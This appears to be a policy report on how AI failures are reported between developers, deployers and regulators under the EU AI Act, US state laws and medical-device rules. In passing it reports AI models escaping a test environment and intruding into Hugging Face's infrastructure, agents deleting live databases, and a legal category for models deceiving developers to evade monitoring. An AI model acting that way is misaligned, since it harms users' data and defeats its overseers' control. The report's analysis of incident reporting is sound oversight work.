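An observer who sees five cases can't tell which system produced them. In reality the observer doesn't know N either. The formula also assumes that the two routes don't overlap, but a company could both write to its supplier and post on X. Crane may have done both without journalists hearing about it.

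Publicity can also change how a developer responds. OpenAI identified and suspended FoloToy within days of a prominent consumer group publishing damaging findings. A two-line email from a small software firm about wrong dates in CVs might wait much longer for a response. To estimate r, researchers would need developers to disclose how many private reports they receive and what they do about them. Anthropic's 2025 account of its server bugs did not include such totals.

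### What developers tell companies downstream

A developer that learns of a fault could also warn its other customers. People had already posted about similar events before PocketOS lost its database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection, which ends six weeks before that loss, includes a case in which Claude Code deleted an entire live system containing two and a half years of students' work. A warning about agents with access to live data would have been useful to PocketOS, but it is unclear from the news accounts whether Anthropic or Anysphere had sent one.

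Private warnings, like private complaints, are hard to count, but researchers have examined what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model as of May 2025. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had replaced or changed most of the questions.

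Three groups of questions are relevant. "Usage data" covers how much people use the model, for what and where. "Impact" covers which products, businesses and governments use it. "Monitoring" has seven questions about what happens after release, including whether the company discloses major security incidents and misuse, and whether it offers a way to send feedback and summarises what it receives.

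| Company | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| AI21 Labs | 20% | 71% | 71% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| Amazon | 20% | 0% | 57% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Mistral | 0% | 14% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Midjourney | 20% | 29% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
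| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

Four companies scored zero for monitoring, so at most nine of the 13 met the standard for disclosing incidents or feedback. The number could be lower, because a company could also score on other monitoring questions, such as whether it legally protects outside researchers. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic comes entirely from its bug bounty, a public offer to pay people who find flaws.

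A high score on the index doesn't always mean that a company knows what happens downstream, because a developer can earn a point by admitting that it lacks some information and naming the party that holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, scored highest on usage, but both said they lacked information from deploying businesses about how much those businesses used their models and for what.

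Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reaches a similar picture from more than 150 documents. The nonprofit rated the progress of 13 model providers since 2025, separating the leaders in each practice from the rest:

| Practice | Leaders' progress | Progress of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about usage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
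| Sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

Both of the report's usage ratings for the rest of the field describe progress, so they don't show how many companies publish incidents. But Partnership on AI concludes that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. It finds that providers voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook wider harm to users, and that they put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about other safety problems. It also warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to private channels, which would leave most customers without it.

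When developers publish information about incidents, it is often about attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from eight months of attempts to use Claude for purposes such as hacking, fraud and surveillance. A bank's security team could learn from it which attacks to expect, but the software firm behind the mattress shop's assistant would find nothing in it about whether Claude misreads tables.

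The software firm could learn more from a change log, the developer's public list of updates to a model. All 13 companies in the index publish one. If the shop's complaints began just after an update, the firm would have good reason to test the old and new versions. But six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, don't publish a clear policy for numbering and retiring versions, which can make it hard for customers to tell which version they are using.

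The log would help the shopper only if she knew which model had answered her and whether the shop's software had switched to the new version. She would learn more from the returns policy.

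## What does the EU AI Act require each party to report?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report some serious failures, mostly to public authorities. From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk AI system will have to tell the company that sold it about a serious incident, and that company will have to tell a regulator. Neither will have a general duty to tell the separate company that trained the model. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents, but in practice this duty starts only when they learn that their model contributed to one.

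The Act assigns duties by legal role. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. In the hiring example, the employer is the deployer, the software firm is the system's provider, and the developer is the model's provider. The cloud host has no obvious role, because the Act's definition of a distributor covers companies that pass on AI systems, not models.

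Most of the reporting duties depend on whether a "serious incident" has happened. Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
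- serious harm to property or the environment.

The table lists the main duties to pass on information.

| Who must act | Whom it must tell | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26(5)) | The system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | A serious incident | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
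| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | The authority in the country where the incident happened | A serious incident with a likely link to the system | 2 to 15 days | August 2026, but with little effect yet |
| The same provider, if the EU's AI Office supervises the system (Article 75(1a)) | The AI Office | The same | The same | The same |
| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 20) | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers | The system breaks the Act's rules | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
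| Developer of a model with systemic risk (Article 55(1)(c)) | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| Developer of a general-purpose model (Article 53(1)(b)) | Companies that want to build on the model | No incident needed | Must keep the information up to date | August 2025 |

The model's developer is not a recipient in any row.

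### From the deployer to the authority

An AI system is high-risk if its use is on a list in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, education and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. Article 26(5) gives deployers of these systems three levels of duty:

- **Ordinary monitoring.** The deployer must watch how the system performs and, "where relevant", inform the provider. This has no deadline.
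- **A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.** If the deployer has reason to think that normal use creates such a risk, it must stop using the system. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.
- **A serious incident.** The deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duty to report.

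The 24-hour rule still appears to be only a proposal. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission released a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and several lists in the draft end in a placeholder.

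Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months (Article 26(6)). That is about six times as long as OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep business customers' exchanges. But the Act describes the logs by their purpose, such as helping to identify risks, and doesn't clearly require them to contain every prompt and answer. The employer's log might record that the assistant scored a CV at 14:02 without including the text the model received.

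The provider must collect and analyse information about how its system performs throughout its life, including information from deployers (Article 72). Spain's AI regulator has published advice on this, which recommends tracking performance indicators, setting automatic alerts and testing accuracy regularly, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. A software firm that followed this advice might discover the confusion between years and months without receiving a complaint.

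Once the provider finds a likely link between its system and a serious incident, it must report immediately. It has at most 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

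Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files as examples of such changes. This rule protects evidence held by the provider, but a model developer that doesn't know about the incident could still update the model or delete its own records.

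### Reports by model developers

Article 55(1)(c) requires developers to report serious incidents only for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the Act's duties for such models, but warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the threshold.

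The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. Under Measure 3.5 of its *Safety & Security Chapter* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), signatories must monitor their models after release. They must consider methods such as collecting users' feedback, offering incident forms and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, but they don't have to use every one. If they sell their own applications, they must also monitor the model in those applications.

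The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, has started to look at how they monitor their models. In July 2026 it told signatories that monitoring can include analysing real use of a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Some asked about monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But a developer may have little real use to analyse if its customers hold the records of users' exchanges with the model.

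Measure 9.1 commits signatories to looking for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also help downstream companies and users report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". These commitments bind only the signatories, so the software firm doesn't have to use the channel. The employer may not know it exists.

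The deadlines in Measure 9.3 look much like those in Article 73, but they start at a different point.

| | System provider, Article 73 | Model developer, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement | 15 days |
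| The clock starts when | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident | The developer learns of its model's involvement |

A developer that nobody tells about an incident therefore has no reporting deadline under the Code. Even if it read in a newspaper that a hiring tool had discriminated against applicants, it would have no deadline if the article didn't name the model. A company could exploit this by avoiding learning about incidents, though a signatory that did so would break its commitment to look for them.

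After the first report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Measure 9.4 requires it to keep the documentation for at least five years. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the reporting template has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

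The final report must include a root-cause analysis, which under Measure 9.2 covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed. For the wrong CV summary, the inputs would include the CV, the text from the PDF converter and the software firm's instructions. Under zero data retention (ZDR), or on Amazon Bedrock, the developer would normally hold none of these. Signatories to the Code report "to the best of their knowledge" and can record which information they lack, so a developer could submit a report that met the Code's requirements but didn't explain the failure.

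A recital in the Code warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of it, and that developers therefore need to keep records beforehand. But for most applications, downstream companies have those records. The same recital says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make developers less reluctant to report.

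The duty works best when developers discover failures themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI was running the test, so it didn't depend on a shop or employer to pass on a complaint. It disclosed the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report but might not cover future incidents. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

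### The missing duty to tell the developer

Articles 20, 26, 72 and 73 set out what deployers and system providers must do after a failure, but none requires them to inform the developer of a separate model. The recitals explaining the 2026 amendment's changes don't mention adding such a duty, and the draft guidance doesn't suggest one.

The software firm might still tell the developer, because it has to investigate a serious incident and may be unable to test the model properly without help. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for large companies.

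But Article 25(4) covers what the supplier gives the system provider. The developer would learn of the fault if the software firm asked why the model had confused years with months. But if the firm fixed the problem by rewriting its own instructions, it could satisfy the authority without contacting the developer. The companies could agree to report faults to each other, but Article 25(4) doesn't require this.

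The developer might also learn of incidents from the authorities. A national authority that receives a serious incident report must immediately notify the Commission, which includes the AI Office, so the Commission could hold reports about several applications that use the same model. The Code expects signatories to consider relevant information that the AI Office sends them. However, neither Article 73 nor the Code requires the AI Office to forward such reports, and the Office would first have to work out that the applications shared a model.

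This gap largely disappears when the developer also makes the application. The amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems where the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. If such a system is high-risk, Article 75(1a) requires its provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. If OpenAI sold a hiring assistant built on one of its own models, it would report serious incidents itself and could also correct the model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

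The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, even if another company made the model. A platform that used an outside model in a high-risk hiring tool would report to the AI Office but would have no duty to tell the model's developer. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

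### Information for customers, and complaints

The Act does more to send information downstream, from developers to the businesses that build on their models. Under Article 53(1)(b), developers of general-purpose models must give these businesses documentation that explains what the models can and cannot do. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The developer must keep the documentation up to date, but it can't list a fault that nobody has reported to it. If the software firm doesn't report the misread CVs, the developer's documentation may not mention the problem to the insurer and the hospital that use the same model.

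Article 20 creates a similar duty for the software firm. If the firm has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct, withdraw or disable the system and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The employer would learn about the fault in the assistant, but customers of other firms that use the same model would not.

Article 85 also lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected breach of the Act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an online form for complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. Complainants provide proof of identity, contact details and an account of what happened. The form can't be used for complaints about model developers' obligations. Only companies that build on the model can make those, through a separate channel under Article 89(2).

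Neither route is designed for reporting faults. The software firm would have to argue that the developer had broken a legal duty, for example by supplying inadequate documentation. A developer doesn't necessarily break any duty if its model sometimes misreads two-column CVs. A firm that wants the fault fixed may also be reluctant to begin by accusing its supplier of breaking the law.

### Which duties already apply?

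Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These sections contain deployers' duties, the rules on supplier agreements and the duty to tell customers about corrections.

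Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, doesn't postpone them. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also says the general date still applies except where the amendment set a specific one. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists both articles as applicable from 2 August 2026. So, on paper, providers of high-risk systems already have to monitor them and report serious incidents.

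Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, has been postponed. A software firm whose hiring tool caused a serious incident today could argue that the tool isn't yet legally high-risk. A regulator might reply that lawmakers deliberately left Article 73 in force. Even if the regulator were right, the employer using the tool would have no duty until December 2027 to tell the firm about the incident.

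Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same product, so an assistant launched in 2026 could still be on sale in 2029 without creating reporting duties for the software firm or the employer. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

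Article 111 doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying AI model is a significant change. A software firm may switch to a newer model without changing anything else. If that counts as a significant change, many hiring tools will soon come under the Act. Otherwise, a firm could keep an old product outside the reporting rules even after the product's behaviour had changed considerably.

Model developers' duties already apply, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers therefore have the clearest reporting duty in the chain for now, although they are usually the furthest from the people harmed.

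### The hiring assistant

If the software firm launches its hiring assistant in January 2028, the new rules will already be in force. The assistant is high-risk because Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system to help make decisions about them (Article 26(11)). A rejected applicant may also have a right to an explanation of the assistant's role in the decision (Article 86). If the explanation mentioned eight months of experience, she could spot the mistake herself.

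That still wouldn't make the mistake a serious incident. It killed nobody and damaged no property or infrastructure. She lost a chance at a job, but misreading one CV isn't necessarily discrimination or another breach of fundamental rights law. The draft guidance would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale". The employer should tell the software firm about the mistake if it is relevant to monitoring, but has no deadline. The software firm would have nothing to report to an authority under Article 73.

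The answer changes if the fault affects one group much more than others. Suppose a two-column CV format is common among applicants from one ethnic minority, and the assistant wrongly rejects hundreds of them. One of the draft guidance's examples of a reportable breach is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity. The guidance also covers indirect harm, such as when an employer considers only the candidates who pass the AI's first check. Lawyers might still argue over whether this case fits, because the assistant does not use ethnicity to assess applicants.

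If it does, the companies could meet every deadline and still lose evidence:

- **10 February.** The assistant misreads a CV. The developer stores the exchange for 30 days.
- **1 March.** The employer notices the pattern.
- **2 March.** The employer tells the software firm, within the proposed 24-hour limit.
- **11 March.** The developer deletes its record of the exchange.
- **16 March.** The software firm reports to the national authority, 15 days after the employer noticed.
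- **20 March.** The software firm decides that the model may be at fault and contacts the developer.

By then the developer needs copies from the software firm or the employer, and it can investigate if their logs contain the full prompts. If the model has systemic risk and the developer signed the Code, the developer now has up to 15 days to report to the AI Office. If the software firm had never contacted the developer, it could have remained unaware of the failure even though the authority and the Commission both had a report.

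If the same fault harmed applicants in several countries and counted as a widespread infringement, the software firm would have only two days to report it. The authorities would hear of the case before the developer deleted the February record, but the software firm still wouldn't have to contact the developer.

### A shop's chatbot

Suppose a customer asks the mattress shop's assistant whether she can leave an electric blanket on under a folded duvet, and it wrongly answers yes. The blanket overheats, and she spends several days in hospital with burns.

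This harm meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, because the draft guidance treats an injury that requires a hospital stay as serious. But a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions isn't normally high-risk, so the shop has no duty under Article 26 to tell the software firm, and the software firm has no duty under Article 73 to tell an authority. The customer would usually have a right to know that she was talking to an AI, because that rule isn't limited to high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU AI Act- Final Guidelines on Transparency Obligations under Article 50*). The rule doesn't require anyone to tell her which model wrote the answer.

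The model's developer may have to report the injury even though the shop and the software firm don't. Its duty under Article 55(1)(c) depends on whether the model has systemic risk, not on whether the application is high-risk. If the shop's assistant runs on a model with systemic risk, and the developer learns that the model contributed to the burns, it has 15 days under the Code to tell the AI Office. But the developer is the company least likely to hear about the injury. If the assistant runs on a model without systemic risk, none of the companies has to report the injury under the Act.

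The customer could complain under Article 85 only if she had grounds to think someone had broken the Act, and a dangerous answer isn't a breach in itself. Other laws, such as those on product liability, may help her. But even if she won a claim against the shop, the developer might not learn what its model had written.

A talking toy like FoloToy's bear is harder to classify. It could be high-risk if its AI is a safety component and EU toy law requires an outside body to assess the toy. Under the amended definition, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent danger or if its failure endangers people. The bear's conversation was meant to entertain, but telling a child how to light a match could endanger them. The high-risk rules for toys don't apply until August 2028, so a toymaker has no clear reporting duty under Article 73 before then.

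### The case for a narrow trigger

Requiring reports of every AI failure would give authorities far more reports than they could handle. According to the draft guidance, the limit to serious incidents filters out information that needs no action from authorities. If hiring tools in one country read 10 million CVs a year, and one summary in 1,000 contained a mistake that changed the score, providers would send 10,000 reports a year, or 40 every working day, for this type of application alone.

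Each report also creates work for the provider, which must investigate without delay under Article 73, and for the authority, which must take appropriate measures within seven days. If authorities had to act on every misread date, they might overlook a report about a death. The AI Office also has limited staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and expected it to supervise only a small number of developers.

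These are good reasons not to report every failure to a regulator, but they apply less to reports between companies. The software firm could send the developer a short description of the fault and a count of how often it occurred, without starting an official investigation or requiring the developer to respond to each case within seven days.

A narrow trigger can also miss harm that builds up across many applications. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming that one system and one event cause each incident. Its main concern is AI systems that affect one another, such as pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without any explicit agreement. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the final guidance to recognise harm that accumulates over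 time or results from such interactions.

A fault in a shared model can cause a similar problem even if the applications never interact. Suppose 200 software firms use the same model, and each firm's hiring tool wrongly rejects 50 applicants from the same minority, for a total of 10,000 people. The draft guidance doesn't say how many people must be affected for a breach to be "large-scale", so each firm might decide that 50 is too few to report. Under the current rules, the authorities might then receive no reports, and neither they nor the developer would know that the fault had affected all 200 firms' tools.

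## How well do other reporting laws move failures up a supply chain?

Most laws on reporting failures require companies to report to a government, and few require anyone to tell the maker of the part that failed. Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report catastrophic incidents, but the laws don't require this of businesses that use the models. Since the early 1990s, US hospitals have had to tell manufacturers about deaths and serious injuries from medical devices, but some have not done so. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies to tell a component's maker about security weaknesses, but most wrong AI answers are not security weaknesses.

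| Law | Who must report | To whom | Does the component's maker find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the largest models | State authorities | The developer reports only what it already knows |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect | Deployers and developers of high-risk systems | The attorney general and, for developers, known deployers | Only if a deployer chose to tell it |
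| US medical-device rules | Hospitals and device manufacturers | Manufacturers and the federal regulator | The maker of the finished device should, but its suppliers may not |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | The component's maker, and authorities in some cases | Yes, if the fault is a security vulnerability |

### State laws on the largest AI models

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI laws, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

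- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

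A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude most wrong answers, however much harm they do. Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends the wrong dose of a drug and makes 100 patients seriously ill. That exceeds the threshold of 50, but recommending a wrong dose probably isn't any of the three kinds of conduct. The burns from the electric blanket, which a developer might have to report in the EU, wouldn't count in California either, and neither would the deletion of PocketOS's database, which injured nobody.

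New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before the governor signed it, repeats California's four categories almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements in the three states as substantially the same. The deadlines differ:

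| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | The developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

California's law is already in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* published by the New York State Senate, which is also the source for the New York deadlines. Illinois kept its deadlines in the signed law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reports among the duties that begin there in January 2028.

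In all three states, as under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline depends on what the developer knows, so the deadline doesn't help if only the developer's customers know about an incident.

Those customers have no duty to report. California's definition of a frontier developer covers only a company that has trained a frontier model and used, or intends to use, the required computing power itself, so a software firm that adjusts someone else's model with its own data would not normally qualify. The law's findings mention a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That aim is reasonable, but the definition excludes nearly everyone who deals with the people a model harms.

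California must set up a channel for customers and members of the public to report voluntarily, and so must New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send, but it "may" review those from the public.

A voluntary report also might not reach the developer. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list the model's developer as a recipient. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly summary, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so a developer might not recognise its own model.

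When they release a new frontier model, developers in California and Illinois must publish a way for people to contact them. A software firm could use this to report a fault, but the laws don't require the developer to reply or investigate. The Illinois bill also requires large developers to name three contacts to answer questions from the government. The state must leave these contacts' details out of its public list.

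Fines apply to even fewer companies than the duty to report. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for a "large frontier developer". The Illinois bill sets the same amounts and defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would not face these fines for failing to report it.

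Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets the office in charge consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to make developers explain what went wrong, but the section doesn't mention companies that only use a model.

### Colorado's abandoned duty to warn

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers to act on some reports from their customers. The Act covered high-risk AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. If a deployer credibly reported to a developer that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, the developer would have had to warn the state's attorney general and all known deployers of the system within 90 days. The same deadline would have applied if the developer found the discrimination in its own tests.

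Suppose an employer found that the hiring assistant was rejecting applicants from one ethnic minority because of their CV format. Once the employer reported this, the software firm would have had to warn the other employers that used the assistant. That report could have protected applicants at hundreds of companies, even if no other employer had noticed the problem.

However, the first step was voluntary, because the Act required the employer to report discrimination it discovered to the attorney general but not to the software firm. The Act also covered only discrimination, so a misread date that affected applicants at random would not have triggered a warning. Because the software firm would usually have been the system's developer, the warning would have gone to other employers and not necessarily to the company that trained the model.

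Nobody will find out how well this would have worked, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the 2024 Act was due to start. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the old Act will therefore never take effect and the new one drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the new approach "lighter-touch".

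Colorado will still regulate automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. An applicant who learns that a tool helped reject her has a better chance of spotting a mistake. But telling people about a tool in advance doesn't warn its other users after it fails.

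### What happened when hospitals had to report

Medical device reporting has a much longer history than AI reporting. A hospital chooses an infusion pump made by another company and uses it on a patient, much as an employer uses an AI hiring assistant on an applicant. If the pump fails, the hospital sees the harm, but the manufacturer has the design documents.

In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More serious problems were even less likely to reach it. Manufacturers heard about a much larger share, probably because a hospital with a broken pump needs a repair or a replacement. At the time, manufacturers had to report certain problems to the FDA, but hospitals did not.

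Congress extended the duty to hospitals in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. The resulting rules depend on how much harm the device did:

| What happened | Whom the hospital must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A device may have contributed to a death | The manufacturer and the FDA | 10 working days |
| A device may have contributed to a serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the hospital doesn't know who made the device | 10 working days |
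| A device malfunctioned without serious harm | Nobody | None |

Under US rules, a hospital must report a serious injury involving a medical device to the manufacturer, which can investigate the device, or to the FDA if it can't identify the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days. A similar rule for AI would require a business using an AI system to report failures first to the company that supplied it. The EU AI Act will require roughly this of deployers of high-risk systems.

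The duty did not end under-reporting. In 2016 the FDA described inspections of 17 hospitals it had chosen after publicity about harm from particular devices. Some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries, and some lacked adequate procedures for telling the FDA or the manufacturer. The FDA didn't believe these hospitals were unusual, but 17 hospitals chosen this way can't show how common the problem was.

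One of the devices was the power morcellator, which cuts tissue into small pieces so that a surgeon can remove it through a small opening. If the patient has an undetected cancer in her uterus, the instrument can spread it. Surgeons had used morcellators since the 1990s, but the FDA received no reports of this harm until December 2013. Doctors may have blamed the cancer rather than the instrument, just as the software firm might blame its own instructions for a mistake by the model.

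Hospital staff often fail to report harm even within their own organisation. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared known cases of harm to Medicare patients with hospitals' internal reports. Staff had reported only 14% of the cases and had not recognised about 60% as something to report. The study covered all kinds of harm, not just harm from devices, but a hospital can't pass on a device failure that its staff never record.

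*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database to meet their legal duties. Manufacturers must therefore be learning about many failures, whether from hospitals, doctors or patients. But the estimate covers only submitted reports, so it doesn't show how many failures went unreported.

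The exemption for malfunctions without serious harm also leaves out a lot of information. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. At those rates, a rule limited to major harm would miss more than 99% of incidents, including many early signs of the faults that cause major harm.

Even a perfect hospital report reaches only the company that makes the finished device. If a pump fails because of a faulty sensor, the manufacturer has to trace the fault and may then complain to the sensor's supplier. The hospital has no duty to do either. In the hiring example, the software firm is like the pump manufacturer, and the model developer is like the sensor supplier.

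### AI in the FDA's reports

The FDA has authorised hundreds of devices that use AI, so its database also gives some direct evidence of how well this kind of reporting works for AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) looked for reports on about 950 devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. It found fewer than 1,000 reports, most of them about a handful of products. The other products might be very safe, or people might not have recognised or reported their mistakes.

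Many reports don't contain enough information to show whether the AI was at fault. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI:

| Could the AI have contributed? | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly | 108 | 25% |
| The report had too little information to tell | 148 | 35% |
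| The remaining reports | 173 | 40% |

For every three reports in which AI may have played a part, about four others left it unclear whether it could have. These reports came from a system with trained reporters, standard forms and legal duties, so a report about a shop's chatbot would probably contain less information.

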